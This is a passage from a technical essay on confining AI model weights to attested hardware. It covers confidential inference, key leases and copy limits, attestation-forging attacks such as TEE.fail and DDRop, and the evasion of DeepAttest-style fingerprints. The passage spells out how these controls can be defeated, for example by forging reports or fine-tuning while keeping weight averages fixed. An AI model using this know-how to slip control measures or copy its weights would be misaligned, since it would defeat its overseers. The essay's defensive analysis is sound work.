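A common reply to the Bliss hack is that Microsoft's protection still succeeded. In the online discussion *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, opened by crtasm, commenters point out that Microsoft stopped making the Xbox One in 2020 and that its successor had been on sale for more than five years. The design had to protect game sales only for as long as there were sales to protect, and it did. TechSpot likewise judges that the practical threat to Microsoft may be limited. The reply is right about the commercial aim. It also counters the claim that hardware protection is pointless once an attacker holds the device, since millions of people held this one for over a decade.

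It is less clear how much of that time was due to the design itself. Commenters noted that most Xbox One games were also available on the PC, so pirates had easier targets. Microsoft also let anyone register for a developer mode and run their own programs, which one commenter remembered a Microsoft developer describing as a deliberate way to separate hobbyists from pirates. The PlayStation 3 fits the same pattern. Sony at first allowed owners to install Linux, and bushing and colleagues argued that the console's security should be counted as lasting twelve months from when Sony began to close this option, rather than four years from release. A copy authority could offer little of this kind, because its opponents want to run an altered lineage, which the system exists to prevent.

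The twelve years also measure only the time until the complete break. In 2024 researchers had already published an attack on a less privileged part of the system. One of the people who worked on it wrote in the same discussion that it was not a proper hack of the console, because the host operating system stayed intact, but that it did expose decrypted games. According to 3mdeb, Chen described in 2019 how a group bought several consoles, scraped the chip away layer by layer, and worked out where to drill to defeat its protections. That attack was outside the $600 limit, so it did not count as a failure of the design, but a chip guarding the weights of a leading AI model would need to withstand it because the weights would be worth far more than ten games.

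Permanent copy control also has no date after which a break stops mattering. An old console is harmless to its maker once customers have moved on to new games, but an old accelerator can still run a model. How much this matters depends on how fast the world's total computing power grows. If it doubles every year, chips more than twelve years old supply at most 1/2^12 of it, or about 0.02%, and an altered lineage confined to them would be tiny. If growth stops, chips with known flaws could come to supply most of the total unless someone destroys them. Attackers can also find new ways to break old designs. *How the Peer Pressure softmod broke the Xbox 360 after 20 years* (Rob, 2026) describes a new software-only method that a developer released in October 2026 for breaking the Xbox 360, which went on sale in 2005.

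Console makers can also enforce their rules through their online services. They can ban a modified console, and they can require the latest update before a player goes online, as Sony did after the 2026 jailbreak. Many owners would rather keep playing with their friends than run unsigned code. An altered AI in a private data center, however, may need nothing from the authority that forbids it, unless its chips stop working without regular renewal. Data centers can keep outside attackers away from the hardware better than living rooms can, using guards and enclosures that erase their keys when opened. These measures don't stop the data center's operator, who has the same physical access as a console owner. The TEE.fail attack used physical access to forge attestations.

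Finally, the console record shows what fairly small groups of people could do, mostly in their spare time, and AI is already helping such people do more. The CyberSec Guru reports that Gaasedelen used AI extensively to write emulators of the boot ROM, so that attacks could be simulated before he tried them on a console. *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do* (Mirchandani, 2026) reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's Codex had helped to break the Switch 2 about sixteen months after it went on sale, though the result still had limitations. Barr argues that people who cannot program can now use AI tools to open their own devices, and expects Sony's contest with them to go on indefinitely. AI can also search a chip design for weaknesses before manufacture, which may favour the designers of future chips. But the boot ROM of a chip already in use cannot be changed, so it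 must withstand every attack that later, more capable AIs find.

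## Confidential inference: giving the decryption key only to attested hardware

Unlike a console maker, which restricts what software its machines run, a developer that sends its weights to someone else's data center wants to keep them from running on unapproved machines. Confidential inference (inference means running a trained model) does this by releasing the decryption key only to attested hardware and keeping the weights encrypted everywhere except inside a TEE.

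*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a design for confidential inference. NVIDIA has since published a reference architecture for running a developer's model on a customer's own servers, and says the model provider keeps exclusive control of the weights. Both designs decrypt the weights before using them. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation directly on encrypted numbers, would avoid this, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for AI inference.

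### From an encrypted file to a running model

The design paper and NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describe broadly the same sequence:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the key to a key service. Anyone who then copies the file from a disk or a network gets unreadable data, though a thief can keep the file in the hope that the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher.
2. The operator's machine starts a TEE and hashes the software that it loads there. These hashes are called measurements. If the operator has changed the software, for example so that it writes the weights to disk, the measurements will not match those of the approved version.
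3. The hardware signs a report containing the verifier's unpredictable number, the measurements and a temporary public key that the TEE has just created. This rules out invented measurements and replayed reports.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the report with the developer's policy. This rules out unapproved software, unexpected firmware, revoked certificates and GPUs in the wrong state. The policy must also reject a TEE in debug mode, because the operator could watch the program's memory.
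5. The key service encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it to the TEE. The message passes through the operator's machine, but the operator cannot read it.
6. The TEE decrypts the weights in protected memory, out of reach of the host's administrator, and starts answering requests.

The temporary public key has to be inside the signed report. If the TEE sent it separately, the operator could forward a genuine report with their own public key, and the key service would encrypt the weights' decryption key in a form the operator could decrypt.

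The program that loads the weights must be able to decrypt them, so the scheme depends on that program not leaking them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loader that contains no secrets, so that every party can read its source code and one loader can serve many models. Reviewers also need to know that the running program came from that source. If only one party compiles it, that party could add code that leaks the weights, and the others would unknowingly approve the resulting hash. A reproducible build avoids this because each party can compile the source separately and check that the resulting files are identical.

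The loader can also stop an instance from copying itself. In the reference design, the TEE can communicate only through one predefined channel to the host. If the model's tools, such as its file system, are outside the TEE, the instance can use them without access to its own weight file.

The weights still need authentication, because an approved machine can load a poisoned file. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* therefore recommends releasing keys only after checking both the machine and the origin of the files.

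### Who can change the policy

Anyone who can edit the key service's policy can give themselves the key, so they effectively have copy authority over every encrypted copy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put the key service.

The most convenient place to keep the decryption key is the cloud provider's own key service, in an account that belongs to the developer. An attacker who takes over an administrator's login there could find the encrypted weights in storage, add themselves to the key's access policy and decrypt the file. The cloud provider could also bypass the policy, since it runs the machines that enforce it.

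Running the service on the developer's own machine removes the cloud provider from this list. The developer then has to protect the keys and write software that verifies attestation reports correctly, which is difficult.

The service can also run inside a TEE, which generates the key and never releases it. The RAND Corporation's two highest security levels for weights, SL4 and SL5, effectively require this. This setup is awkward because some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the service must stay on continuously to keep its keys in memory.

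Two organizations can also share the decision to release a key. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft report from the US standards agency NIST, describes a prototype in which a key broker checks the attestation result against one policy and then sends a request to a separate key manager, which applies its own policy. If different people administer the two, an attacker has to corrupt both. The verifier can also be independent of the cloud provider. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced that customers of Google's Confidential Space service can have Intel check the machines before their keys are released, so Google no longer has to vouch for its own cloud.

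These arrangements reduce the number of people who can abuse the key service alone, but they don't protect against all of them acting together. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised attestation or key-release administrator among the threats its architecture does not address.

### Extending protection to the accelerator

If the TEE covered only a server's main processor (CPU), the weights would be exposed on their way to the accelerator and in its memory. The accelerator can either have a standalone TEE or rely on the CPU's.

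Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *ASCEND-CC*, changed the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator so that it protects weights without trusting the host computer. The host passes along encrypted weights that it cannot read. Before decrypting them, the accelerator blocks the host's access to the memory that the computation will use, and it restores access to the results only after encrypting them. It also checks its list of operations, because a malicious host could insert one that copies the weights out. The protection slowed inference by less than 1% in the two cases the researchers highlight.

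Gu and colleagues note that the confidential mode of NVIDIA's GPUs cannot work without the protected virtual machine on the CPU. That virtual machine receives the key and decrypts the weights, then encrypts them again under a key that it shares with the GPU. It puts the result in a bounce buffer in ordinary memory, and the GPU fetches it and decrypts it internally. Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper, can instead encrypt the connection directly if the CPU supports this, which avoids the extra copying.

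The independent design relies on fewer parties. Dhar and colleagues argue that a CPU TEE also requires a processor and the virtual machine's operating system to work correctly, and that attackers have already undermined such TEEs through side channels (indirect signals such as timing). The TEE.fail attack later added to this concern by forging attestations. In NVIDIA's design, the CPU and the GPU both hold the decrypted weights, so a flaw on either side can expose them. Intel therefore recommends attesting the two together, since a report from the GPU alone does not cover the virtual machine that controls it.

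An independent accelerator has to do all the work that touches secret data. The prototype did this on a single chip, whose 32 GB of memory was too small for a model with 70 billion parameters. Models that don't fit on one chip have to be split across several accelerators, and the connections between them need protection too.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a weaker arrangement for accelerators with no security features of their own. The CPU or hypervisor lets only the TEE communicate with the accelerator, but the weights travel to the accelerator unencrypted. They warn that this is not completely secure.

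### What hardware supports in late 2026

A trillion-parameter model can take up a terabyte of memory, and one H100 has only 80 GB. Confining the largest models to attested hardware therefore depends on how many GPUs can work together in confidential mode.

| NVIDIA hardware | Largest protected group | Connections between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, in eight-GPU servers | 8 GPUs | Unencrypted |
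| Blackwell, in HGX B200 and B300 servers | 8 GPUs | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Encrypted |

The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur describes the Hopper and Blackwell modes, and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* confirms the eight-GPU limit for the B200 and B300. NVIDIA announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, a full rack of equipment, in January 2026 and lists it as in full production. VentureBeat describes it as the first platform with confidential computing across a whole rack. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* names eleven cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave, but does not specify which of them use it across a whole rack.

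Cloud services have lagged behind NVIDIA's hardware in supporting these modes. In June 2026 Google made Hopper GPUs generally available in Confidential Space, according to Lugani and Narjala, but its confidential virtual machines with Blackwell GPUs were still in preview. Leading developers have begun to use the technology outside their own data centers. NVIDIA announced in April that Google's Gemini models were in preview on Blackwell hardware at customers' own sites, where confidential computing protects prompts and fine-tuning data from the people who run the machines.

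Confidential inference reduces throughput (the amount of text generated per second), but estimates of the loss differ. NVIDIA measured a loss of 1.0% to 7.5% when it ran a 397-billion-parameter model on B300 GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports losses of 13% to 27% on Blackwell hardware. In those tests, the GPU's arithmetic ran at 99.8% of normal speed, and most of the loss came from moving data between the CPU and the GPU. NVIDIA's tests used software changes that reduce this delay, so the results may differ partly because of how well each team had tuned its system. Either loss is small enough that a developer with valuable weights would probably accept it.

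### Counting copies, leasing keys and retiring versions

A machine needs the key to load the encrypted weights, so every start-up requires a request to the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging each use of the key to help trace illicit use. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the service offline except when an approved machine needs to load the weights.

To limit the number of live copies, the service also has to know when copies stop, but a machine that loses power cannot report that its copy has stopped. If the service kept counting such copies, they would eventually use up the whole allowance. If it relied on the operator to report them, the operator could report running copies as stopped and start more.

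Short leases would solve this problem. The service would attach an expiry time to each key, and the loader would erase the key and the weights at that time unless it had passed attestation again. There could then never be more live copies than unexpired leases, so the service could enforce a limit of 1,000 copies by refusing to grant another lease while 1,000 were unexpired.

The service can't take a key back, so the loader has to enforce the lease. The policy would approve only loaders that do so, but an attacker who broke into one TEE could keep the weights indefinitely. The loader also needs a clock that the operator cannot slow down or pause. Alternatively, each lease could cover a fixed amount of output, which the loader can measure by itself. This would limit the copies' total work, but the service could no longer count how many were live.

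Shorter leases let the authority withdraw copies sooner, but they make every copy more dependent on the key service. Suppose there are a million copies, and each one renews its lease when half of it has passed:

| Length of lease | Renewals per second | Longest time a withdrawn copy can run | Longest outage that every copy survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 23 | 1 day | 12 hours |
| 1 hour | 556 | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
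| 10 minutes | 3,333 | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |

The number of renewals is manageable in every case, but with 10-minute leases, anyone who can block the key service for 10 minutes can shut down every copy. Machines without a network connection cannot renew at all. Microsoft notes that disconnected sites cannot rely on live revocation and have to enforce their rules locally. An authority that wants short leases therefore has to keep its copies connected.

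Limiting the number of loaded copies only loosely limits their activity. NVIDIA's tests on the B300 ran up to 256 requests at once. If each loaded copy handled that many, 1,000 copies could carry on 256,000 conversations at once. A policy meant to limit what a population of AIs can do should therefore also restrict the type and number of accelerators that each copy may use.

Retiring a version of the weights is simpler if each version has its own key. The service can delete the old key or refuse to release it, and every encrypted copy of that version becomes useless once the machines running it have stopped. This also prevents an attacker from restoring an older signed version, because the machines can't decrypt it without its key.

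Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could start a retired loader with a known flaw, use it to obtain the decryption key, and then exploit the flaw to reach the weights. The hardware's report on that loader would be genuine, so only an up-to-date policy that denies the key to retired loaders can stop the attack.

Companies have deployed these controls to different degrees:

- Key release after attestation is a commercial product. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a supported version from the security company Fortanix.
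- Refusing keys for retired software needs only a change of policy in such systems. Bartock and colleagues describe policies that can require an approved version of the model, current firmware and software that nobody has revoked.
- Leases are a recommendation. Microsoft advises treating key release as a renewable lease that ends when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state. But NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, after which a copy can run until someone stops it.
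- A limit on live copies is only a possibility. The components exist, but neither the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design nor NVIDIA's key-release flow includes one.

Apple already keeps the kind of register that a limit on AI copies would need, though it does so to protect its users' privacy. In June 2026 it extended Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles its devices' harder AI requests, to Google's data centers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a ledger of every Google machine in the service. The companies can add entries to the ledger, but nobody can secretly remove them. Where a compromised component could leak users' data, the software's attestation also depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. The ledger lists machines, not copies of a model, but a copy authority could use a similar one to let outsiders check which machines it had approved.

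### Copies and machines outside the scheme

Encrypting the weights has no effect on unencrypted copies that already exist. Training normally takes place outside a TEE and leaves unencrypted weights on the training servers, in saved checkpoints and in backups. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave both training and backups out of their design, and note that an insecure backup can defeat it. A developer that still has the unencrypted weights can start as many copies as it likes without a key from the key service, so any limit on copies binds the operators who rent or host the model but not the developer.

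The paper mentions that the developer can close this gap by securing the training servers as well as possible and destroying the plain weights after encrypting them. Outsiders would have to take the developer's word for this, because attestation can show what a machine is running but not whether anyone has kept a copy elsewhere.

The stronger option is to train the model inside TEEs, so that the weights never exist unencrypted outside them and even the developer cannot read them. This is much harder than confidential inference. Training a leading model can take many thousands of accelerators, far more than the 72 in a Vera Rubin rack, so a large number of TEEs would have to verify one another and encrypt the traffic between them. Later fine-tuning and any research that examines the weights directly would also have to happen inside TEEs. If the only decryption key were lost, nobody could recover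 the model.

Another gap is that the operator physically controls the machines. The operator can always cut the power, though this only reduces the number of copies running. A successful physical attack could extract the weights and let them run anywhere, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes both physical attacks and side channels.

Finally, the key service has no control over machines that don't request a key. Current accelerators will run any model whose unencrypted weights the operator has, so an altered lineage can run without the service's permission. The service can only withhold the master version. How much that matters to an operator depends on how much better the master version is than the best model available without a key, which might be a leaked copy or an independently trained rival.

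## TEE.fail: an attack that forged attestations

A key service releases the key to a model's weights when it receives a valid signed report, so anyone who can forge the report can get the key. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced that they had forged these reports with equipment costing less than $1,000. Their paper, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues), describes attacks on three TEE designs found in cloud servers: Intel's SGX, which isolates part of a program, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which isolate a whole virtual machine.

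The attacker needs control of the server's operating system and enough physical access to fit an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and a memory module and records the data passing between them without changing it. Earlier research had priced such a setup at about $170,000, and companies that relied on TEEs often argued that only a well-equipped laboratory could attack them this way. Chuang and colleagues used outdated instruments from second-hand marketplaces, and consider the attack within reach of hobbyists.

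### Matching patterns in encrypted memory

The processor encrypts whatever it writes to protected memory, so the interposer records only ciphertext. The researchers did not break the cipher. They relied on the fact that server processors encrypt deterministically, which means that the result depends on three things only:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

As long as the key stays the same, the same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext. Suppose a program repeatedly writes "yes" or "no" to one address, and an observer records the ciphertexts A7, 3C, 3C, A7. The observer can tell that the first and last answers match. If they learn from another source that the first answer was "yes", they can read all four.

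A cryptographic key has far too many possible values for such a dictionary, but software often handles secret numbers in short pieces. In ECDSA, the signature scheme that Sony misused on the PlayStation 3, a common routine splits each signature's secret number *k* into pieces of a few bits and looks up each piece in a small table. With four-bit pieces, for example, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit *k* takes 64 lookups. An observer who can tell the 16 ciphertexts apart can then recover *k* piece by piece.

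Hackers needed two of Sony's signatures because they first had to work out *k*. An observer who has read *k* from memory needs only one signature to find the permanent secret key. Chuang and colleagues recovered a real Intel key from a single signing operation.

### From one stolen key to a false GPU attestation

Attestation for both SGX and TDX depends on one small Intel program, which runs inside a TEE and holds a certified key belonging to that machine. The program's memory is encrypted deterministically like everything else, so the attack could extract the key. The researchers used it to certify their own attestation keys, and could then use any computer to sign SGX or TDX reports with any content. The machines they attacked had "UpToDate" status, Intel's rating for fully updated systems, so an ordinary verifier had no reason to reject the forgeries.

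TEE.fail did not extract AMD's attestation key, which the security processor keeps out of main memory. It did recover signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, running inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. AMD had added ciphertext hiding to stop the host's software from observing encrypted memory, but this does not stop a device attached to the wires outside the processor from doing so. The key that decrypts a model's weights would be in the same memory, though whether an observer could read it depends on how the software handles the key.

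A remote party checks an Intel server with an NVIDIA GPU by examining a TDX report on the virtual machine and an NVIDIA report on the GPU (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). Chuang and colleagues forged the TDX report and presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. They did not have to break the GPU, because the software in the virtual machine is responsible for querying the right GPU, and the forged TDX report falsely indicated that this software was running. They then ran two applications, one of them an interface for a language model, outside any TEE while passing NVIDIA's attestation.

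TEE.fail came a few weeks after two related attacks (The Hacker News, 2025). WireTap, by some of the same researchers, also listened to memory and matched ciphertexts, but it worked only against SGX. Battering RAM redirected memory accesses so that an attacker could reach protected data through a second address. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, said that the device cost less than 50 euros and worked on both Intel and AMD servers. According to Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), the two earlier attacks applied to its third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail extended the listening method to DDR5, the memory in current servers, and so to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and the Xeon 6.

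### What a forged report would do to a key service

Suppose a key service holds the decryption key for a civilization's master weights. An attacker uses an extracted attestation key to sign a report containing the approved loader's measurements, the verifier's unpredictable number and the attacker's own public key. Because the signature is valid and every value matches the policy, the service encrypts the decryption key with the attacker's public key and sends it. The attacker then decrypts the weights on an ordinary computer.

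From then on, none of the loader's restrictions apply, because no approved loader is running. Nothing erases the weights when a lease expires, and the attacker can fine-tune them, pass them on, or start as many copies as the available hardware can run. A service that enforces a limit of 1,000 copies would count all of these copies as one.

The attacker also doesn't need access to a machine that has ever run the model. If the policy accepts any fully updated processor of an approved type, the attacker can buy one and extract its key at home. Guards at the data centers where the model runs would not prevent this.

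Secret Network is a blockchain system that keeps the data in its contracts private. All of its validators, the computers that run the network, share a master key, which they keep inside SGX. Chuang and colleagues read one node's private key from memory and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data. They did this without forging an attestation, so better protection for attestation keys alone would not have prevented it.

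### The makers' reply

Intel and AMD responded that physical attacks of this type are outside their threat models. AMD also says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) defends excluding physical attacks from the threat model and argues that TEE.fail and similar results confirm that choice. A cloud company usually both houses the machine and operates the hypervisor. SEV-SNP is designed to protect customers even if the company misuses the hypervisor, but it relies on the company not to attack the hardware. This is reasonable for a customer who mainly worries about a hacked administrator account, since remote hackers cannot open the server.

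This trade-off is a bad one for anyone who distrusts the owner of the building. KU Leuven lists maintenance staff and government surveillance agencies among the people who could get access. Chuang and colleagues found blockchain networks that let strangers join with their own machines, on the assumption that a TEE removed the need to trust the owner. A copy authority is in the same position if an operator might want unauthorized copies. The chip makers never promised protection against that operator, so the authority has to get it elsewhere.

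### Known processors in guarded buildings

One defence that works on existing hardware is to release keys only to processors on a list. The manufacturer's certificate ties each attestation key to its processor's unique identifier. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that an organization also sign a certificate for each processor it keeps in a secure place. The verifier then compares the identifier in the attestation evidence with the one in the organization's certificate. A key extracted from another processor still makes valid signatures, but the identifier won't match. In Sakurai's tests on Intel machines, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds.

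Intel has introduced a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for its own processors, and AMD can provide registered cloud companies with signing keys that identify them. Unlike ordinary attestation, these schemes provide evidence of who controls the machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes related research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which an attacker silently redirected a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of binding the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the redirection. Sakurai argues that ownership certificates would also help against this attack by restricting connections to machines that the attacker cannot physically reach.

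This defence mostly requires guards, locks and trust. Sakurai's threat model leaves out attackers who can reach the organization's own machines, and with enough machines, even rare break-ins become likely to happen somewhere. Suppose an authority lists 10,000 servers, and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance per year of someone extracting its secrets. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then about 63%, the same as for 10,000 attempts at the Bliss attack. Reducing that chance to 1% would require cutting the yearly risk per server to about one in a million.

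A dishonest owner can also certify a machine and then attack it. The Proof of Cloud Alliance tries to reduce this risk with a shared registry of processors and their locations. Members can witness a machine in person as part of registration, and each addition needs a majority vote. Sakurai considers the expense of these procedures a disadvantage, but a copy authority that doesn't trust data center owners would need something like them.

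### Repairing the memory itself

Randomized encryption would remove the patterns that TEE.fail depends on. The processor would include a value that changes with every write:

ciphertext = E(key, address, counter, data)

Two writes of "yes" to the same address would then look unrelated. The older version of SGX for personal computers had this protection. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel moved to deterministic encryption on servers to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

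The counters take up a lot of memory. If each 64-byte block had an 8-byte counter, 1 TB of data would need another 125 GB for counters. The processor would also have to fetch the counters and prevent an attacker from restoring old ones, which slows memory access. Intel told the researchers that it cannot change the encryption on current processors with an update. Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix.

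Integrity checks detect data that an attacker has altered or replaced. *SecDDR* (2022) proposes putting secret keys and authentication circuits in the memory modules. The processor and the modules would agree on a fresh key at each power-up, and a certificate authority, possibly the memory manufacturer, would vouch for the modules. This would add another company that could undermine an attestation. The design also doesn't stop a device that only observes memory traffic, so a server would need randomized encryption as well.

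### New attacks and partial fixes in 2026

In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed why encryption alone is insufficient. A device built from $159 worth of parts blocks selected writes to DDR5 memory, leaving the old contents in place, and these decrypt normally when the processor reads them. Server TEEs do not check that data is current, so the processor continues with contents the attacker has chosen. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes it as the first attack on DDR5 to interfere with memory as well as observe it.

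To attack TDX, the researchers started their own virtual machine and replaced its recorded measurement with a trusted machine's. Intel's hardware then signed a report containing the false measurement. A key service would release the weights to this machine, as it would after TEE.fail, even though the researchers had not stolen an attestation key. The forgery works even in TDX's stronger integrity mode. In the default mode, the researchers could also read the memory of another customer's virtual machine.

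Other new attacks require no physical access, so guards do not stop them and the makers' exclusion of physical attacks does not apply. *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor can divert the memory accesses of AMD's security processor during start-up, which leaves important protections switched off. The hypervisor can then read protected memory or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* explains how privileged software can recover data from inside AMD processors, including data belonging to protected virtual machines.

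The makers have fixed some of these weaknesses. Current AMD firmware checks at start-up for memory modules that map two addresses to the same location, and Asad and colleagues note that the attestation report records whether the check finished. Shen and Qin (2026) explain in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that Battering RAM evades such a check by creating the second address after start-up. AMD has also issued firmware and processor updates against several earlier software attacks.

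Intel announced in October that it will drop SGX after its forthcoming Diamond Rapids processors and concentrate on TDX. The affected machines will not disappear soon, because Intel will support existing SGX systems into the early 2030s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

### Revocation stops releases but cannot recall weights

If a processor's key leaks, its manufacturer can revoke the certificate, and verifiers that check for revocation will reject the processor's reports. The manufacturer may take time to act after the leak is reported, but Sakurai's design lets the organization that certified the machine withdraw its own certificate without waiting. Neither method helps until someone notices the leak, and a forged report looks the same as an honest one. A key service might detect the same processor requesting keys from two places, but an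 attacker using their own processor would not cause duplicate requests.

Manufacturers can also invalidate keys by firmware version. AMD gives each chip a secret root seed, from which the start-up code derives the seed for firmware version *v*. In simplified form, it hashes the root 255 − *v* times:

seed(v) = H^(255−v)(root)

Someone with the seed for version 10 can hash it once more to get the seed for version 9, but cannot reverse a hash to get the seed for version 11. After AMD repairs a flaw, verifiers can therefore require the new version, which makes keys stolen through the old firmware useless.

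The scheme fails if an attacker obtains the root. Shen and Qin extracted it from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, using only software. They could then forge reports for any firmware version, so requiring newer firmware gives no protection on those chips. The attack starts from a flaw in the boot ROM, which AMD cannot change after manufacture. When they reported this, AMD replied that it saw no need to act because the attack depended on a vulnerability it had already disclosed. A cautious key service would have to refuse the whole generation, including honest operators' machines.

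| Response to a theft | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke one processor's certificate | New releases under that processor's key | Weights already decrypted, and undiscovered thefts |
| Require newer firmware | Keys stolen through the old firmware, if the root seed is safe | Physical attacks on fully updated machines |
| Refuse a processor generation | All reports from that generation | Weights already decrypted |
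| Encrypt the next version of the weights with a new key | Decryption of the new version with the old key | The old version, in any number of copies |

Faster revocation does little to protect the version being stolen. An attacker can download the encrypted weights long in advance and then needs only the decryption key, which is typically 32 bytes long. The theft is complete once the key service's reply delivers that key, so revoking the processor a minute later protects only future releases. The stolen version can still run on any accelerator that accepts unsigned weights, so containing it would require chips that check a model before running it.

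## DeepAttest and the SL5 standard: chips that check models or code before running them

Researchers have designed hardware that checks a model before running it, and a draft security standard would have accelerators check every piece of code.

### DeepAttest: a fingerprint in the weights

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *DeepAttest*, described what they call the first method for a device to check whether a neural network is authorized to run on it. They wanted to give companies that sell AI devices control over which models customers run, so that customers would have to get their models from the same company. The company marks each model for a particular device as follows:

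1. It gives the device its own string of bits, and stores the string in the device's TEE.
2. It turns each 0 into −1 and each 1 into +1, and uses these numbers, b₁ to bᵥ, to combine a set of secret perpendicular vectors, u₁ to uᵥ. The result is the device's fingerprint, f = b₁u₁ + b₂u₂ + … + bᵥuᵥ.
3. It chooses a layer of the model, averages the layer's weights over its outputs to get a shorter list *w*, and multiplies *w* by a secret random matrix *X*.
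4. It trains the model a little further, with a penalty for any difference between *Xw* and *f*:

loss = ordinary loss + γ × (mean squared difference between f and Xw)

The number γ sets how much the fingerprint counts compared with the model's normal task. Many settings of a large network's weights work about equally well, and the extra training finds one that also carries the fingerprint.

When a program tries to run a model, the device pauses it, copies the marked layer into the TEE and calculates *Xw* there. It then measures how far the result points along each secret vector. For example, the string 0010111 gives the fingerprint −u₁ − u₂ + u₃ − u₄ + u₅ + u₆ + u₇. Because the vectors are perpendicular, the device can find each sign separately and turn the signs back into bits. If any bit is wrong, it stops the model. The device repeats the check when the operating system reports a change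 to the model's memory, and at intervals set by a secure timer.

Chen and colleagues tested DeepAttest on four image-recognition networks of 1.3 to 277 MB, with codes for 31 devices and about a tenth of the weights in marked layers. Accuracy changed by less than 0.2 percentage points. With a check every 100 images, the average delay was 7.2% on an Intel processor and 4.4% on a simulated GPU with its own TEE. Energy use rose by 4.1% on the Intel processor and 1.2% on the GPU. To test detection, they added random noise to the marked layers, and small amounts produced wrong bits. The design also shuffles the weights in memory so that an attacker cannot easily find unmarked places to overwrite. They calculated that an attacker who overwrote more than 4% of the memory would escape detection at most 10% of the time.

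### What a fingerprint misses

A hash covers every bit of a file, but DeepAttest's fingerprint depends only on the averages in *w*. Suppose the device averages three weights, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. If an attacker changes them to 0.9, −0.1 and 0.4, the average is still 0.4 and the fingerprint stays the same, but the layer computes something different.

An attacker could therefore fine-tune a marked model while holding these averages fixed. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, there are a million weights, and fixing 1,000 averages still leaves 999,000 degrees of freedom. An attacker who did this in every layer would not need to know which one carries the mark. Random noise is a poor test of this attack because it almost never preserves the averages.

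The device also has to hold the secrets used to read the fingerprint, and anyone who extracts them can fingerprint other models so that the device accepts them. A device that checks digital signatures needs only a public key, which can't be used to sign models. In *Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Systems via Hardware/Software Co-design* (2023), Chen, Fu and colleagues acknowledged that a leak from the TEE could let an attacker forge fingerprints, and that slowing the TEE's timer would make the checks less frequent.

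*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adapts the approach to language models with 1 to 15 billion parameters. It puts the fingerprint in each layer's outputs. The TEE gives a layer secret test inputs and decodes the fingerprint from the result, so keeping the averages of the weights fixed would no longer be enough to pass the check.

In tests on an Arm processor, every layer of the marked models passed and no layer of the unmarked ones did. With the check, generating text took 8% to 9% longer, while running the whole model inside the TEE took several times as long as running it outside. When the researchers fine-tuned four of the 32 layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, those four layers failed the check.

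To save time, the TEE checks only a few randomly chosen layers after every 100 tokens (pieces of words) that the model produces. For a model with 36 layers, it checks four. If an attacker has altered *t* layers, the chance that *r* rounds of checks all miss them is

P = [C(36 − t, 4) / C(36, 4)]^r

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four layers from *n*. Zhang and colleagues give the result for four altered layers, which have a 61% chance of escaping one round but only a 0.7% chance of escaping ten. If the attacker alters a single layer, the same formula gives 89% for one round and 31% for ten. The altered model could then often produce 1,000 tokens before the device stopped it.

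An attacker could also submit the approved model for checking while running a different one. To prevent this, a hypervisor tracks which memory the running model uses, but the design assumes that the operating system reports changes accurately. That assumption may be reasonable for a phone maker worried about dishonest resellers. A data center operator, however, normally controls the operating system and may be the party the check has to restrain.

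### GuardNN: a signed record of what ran

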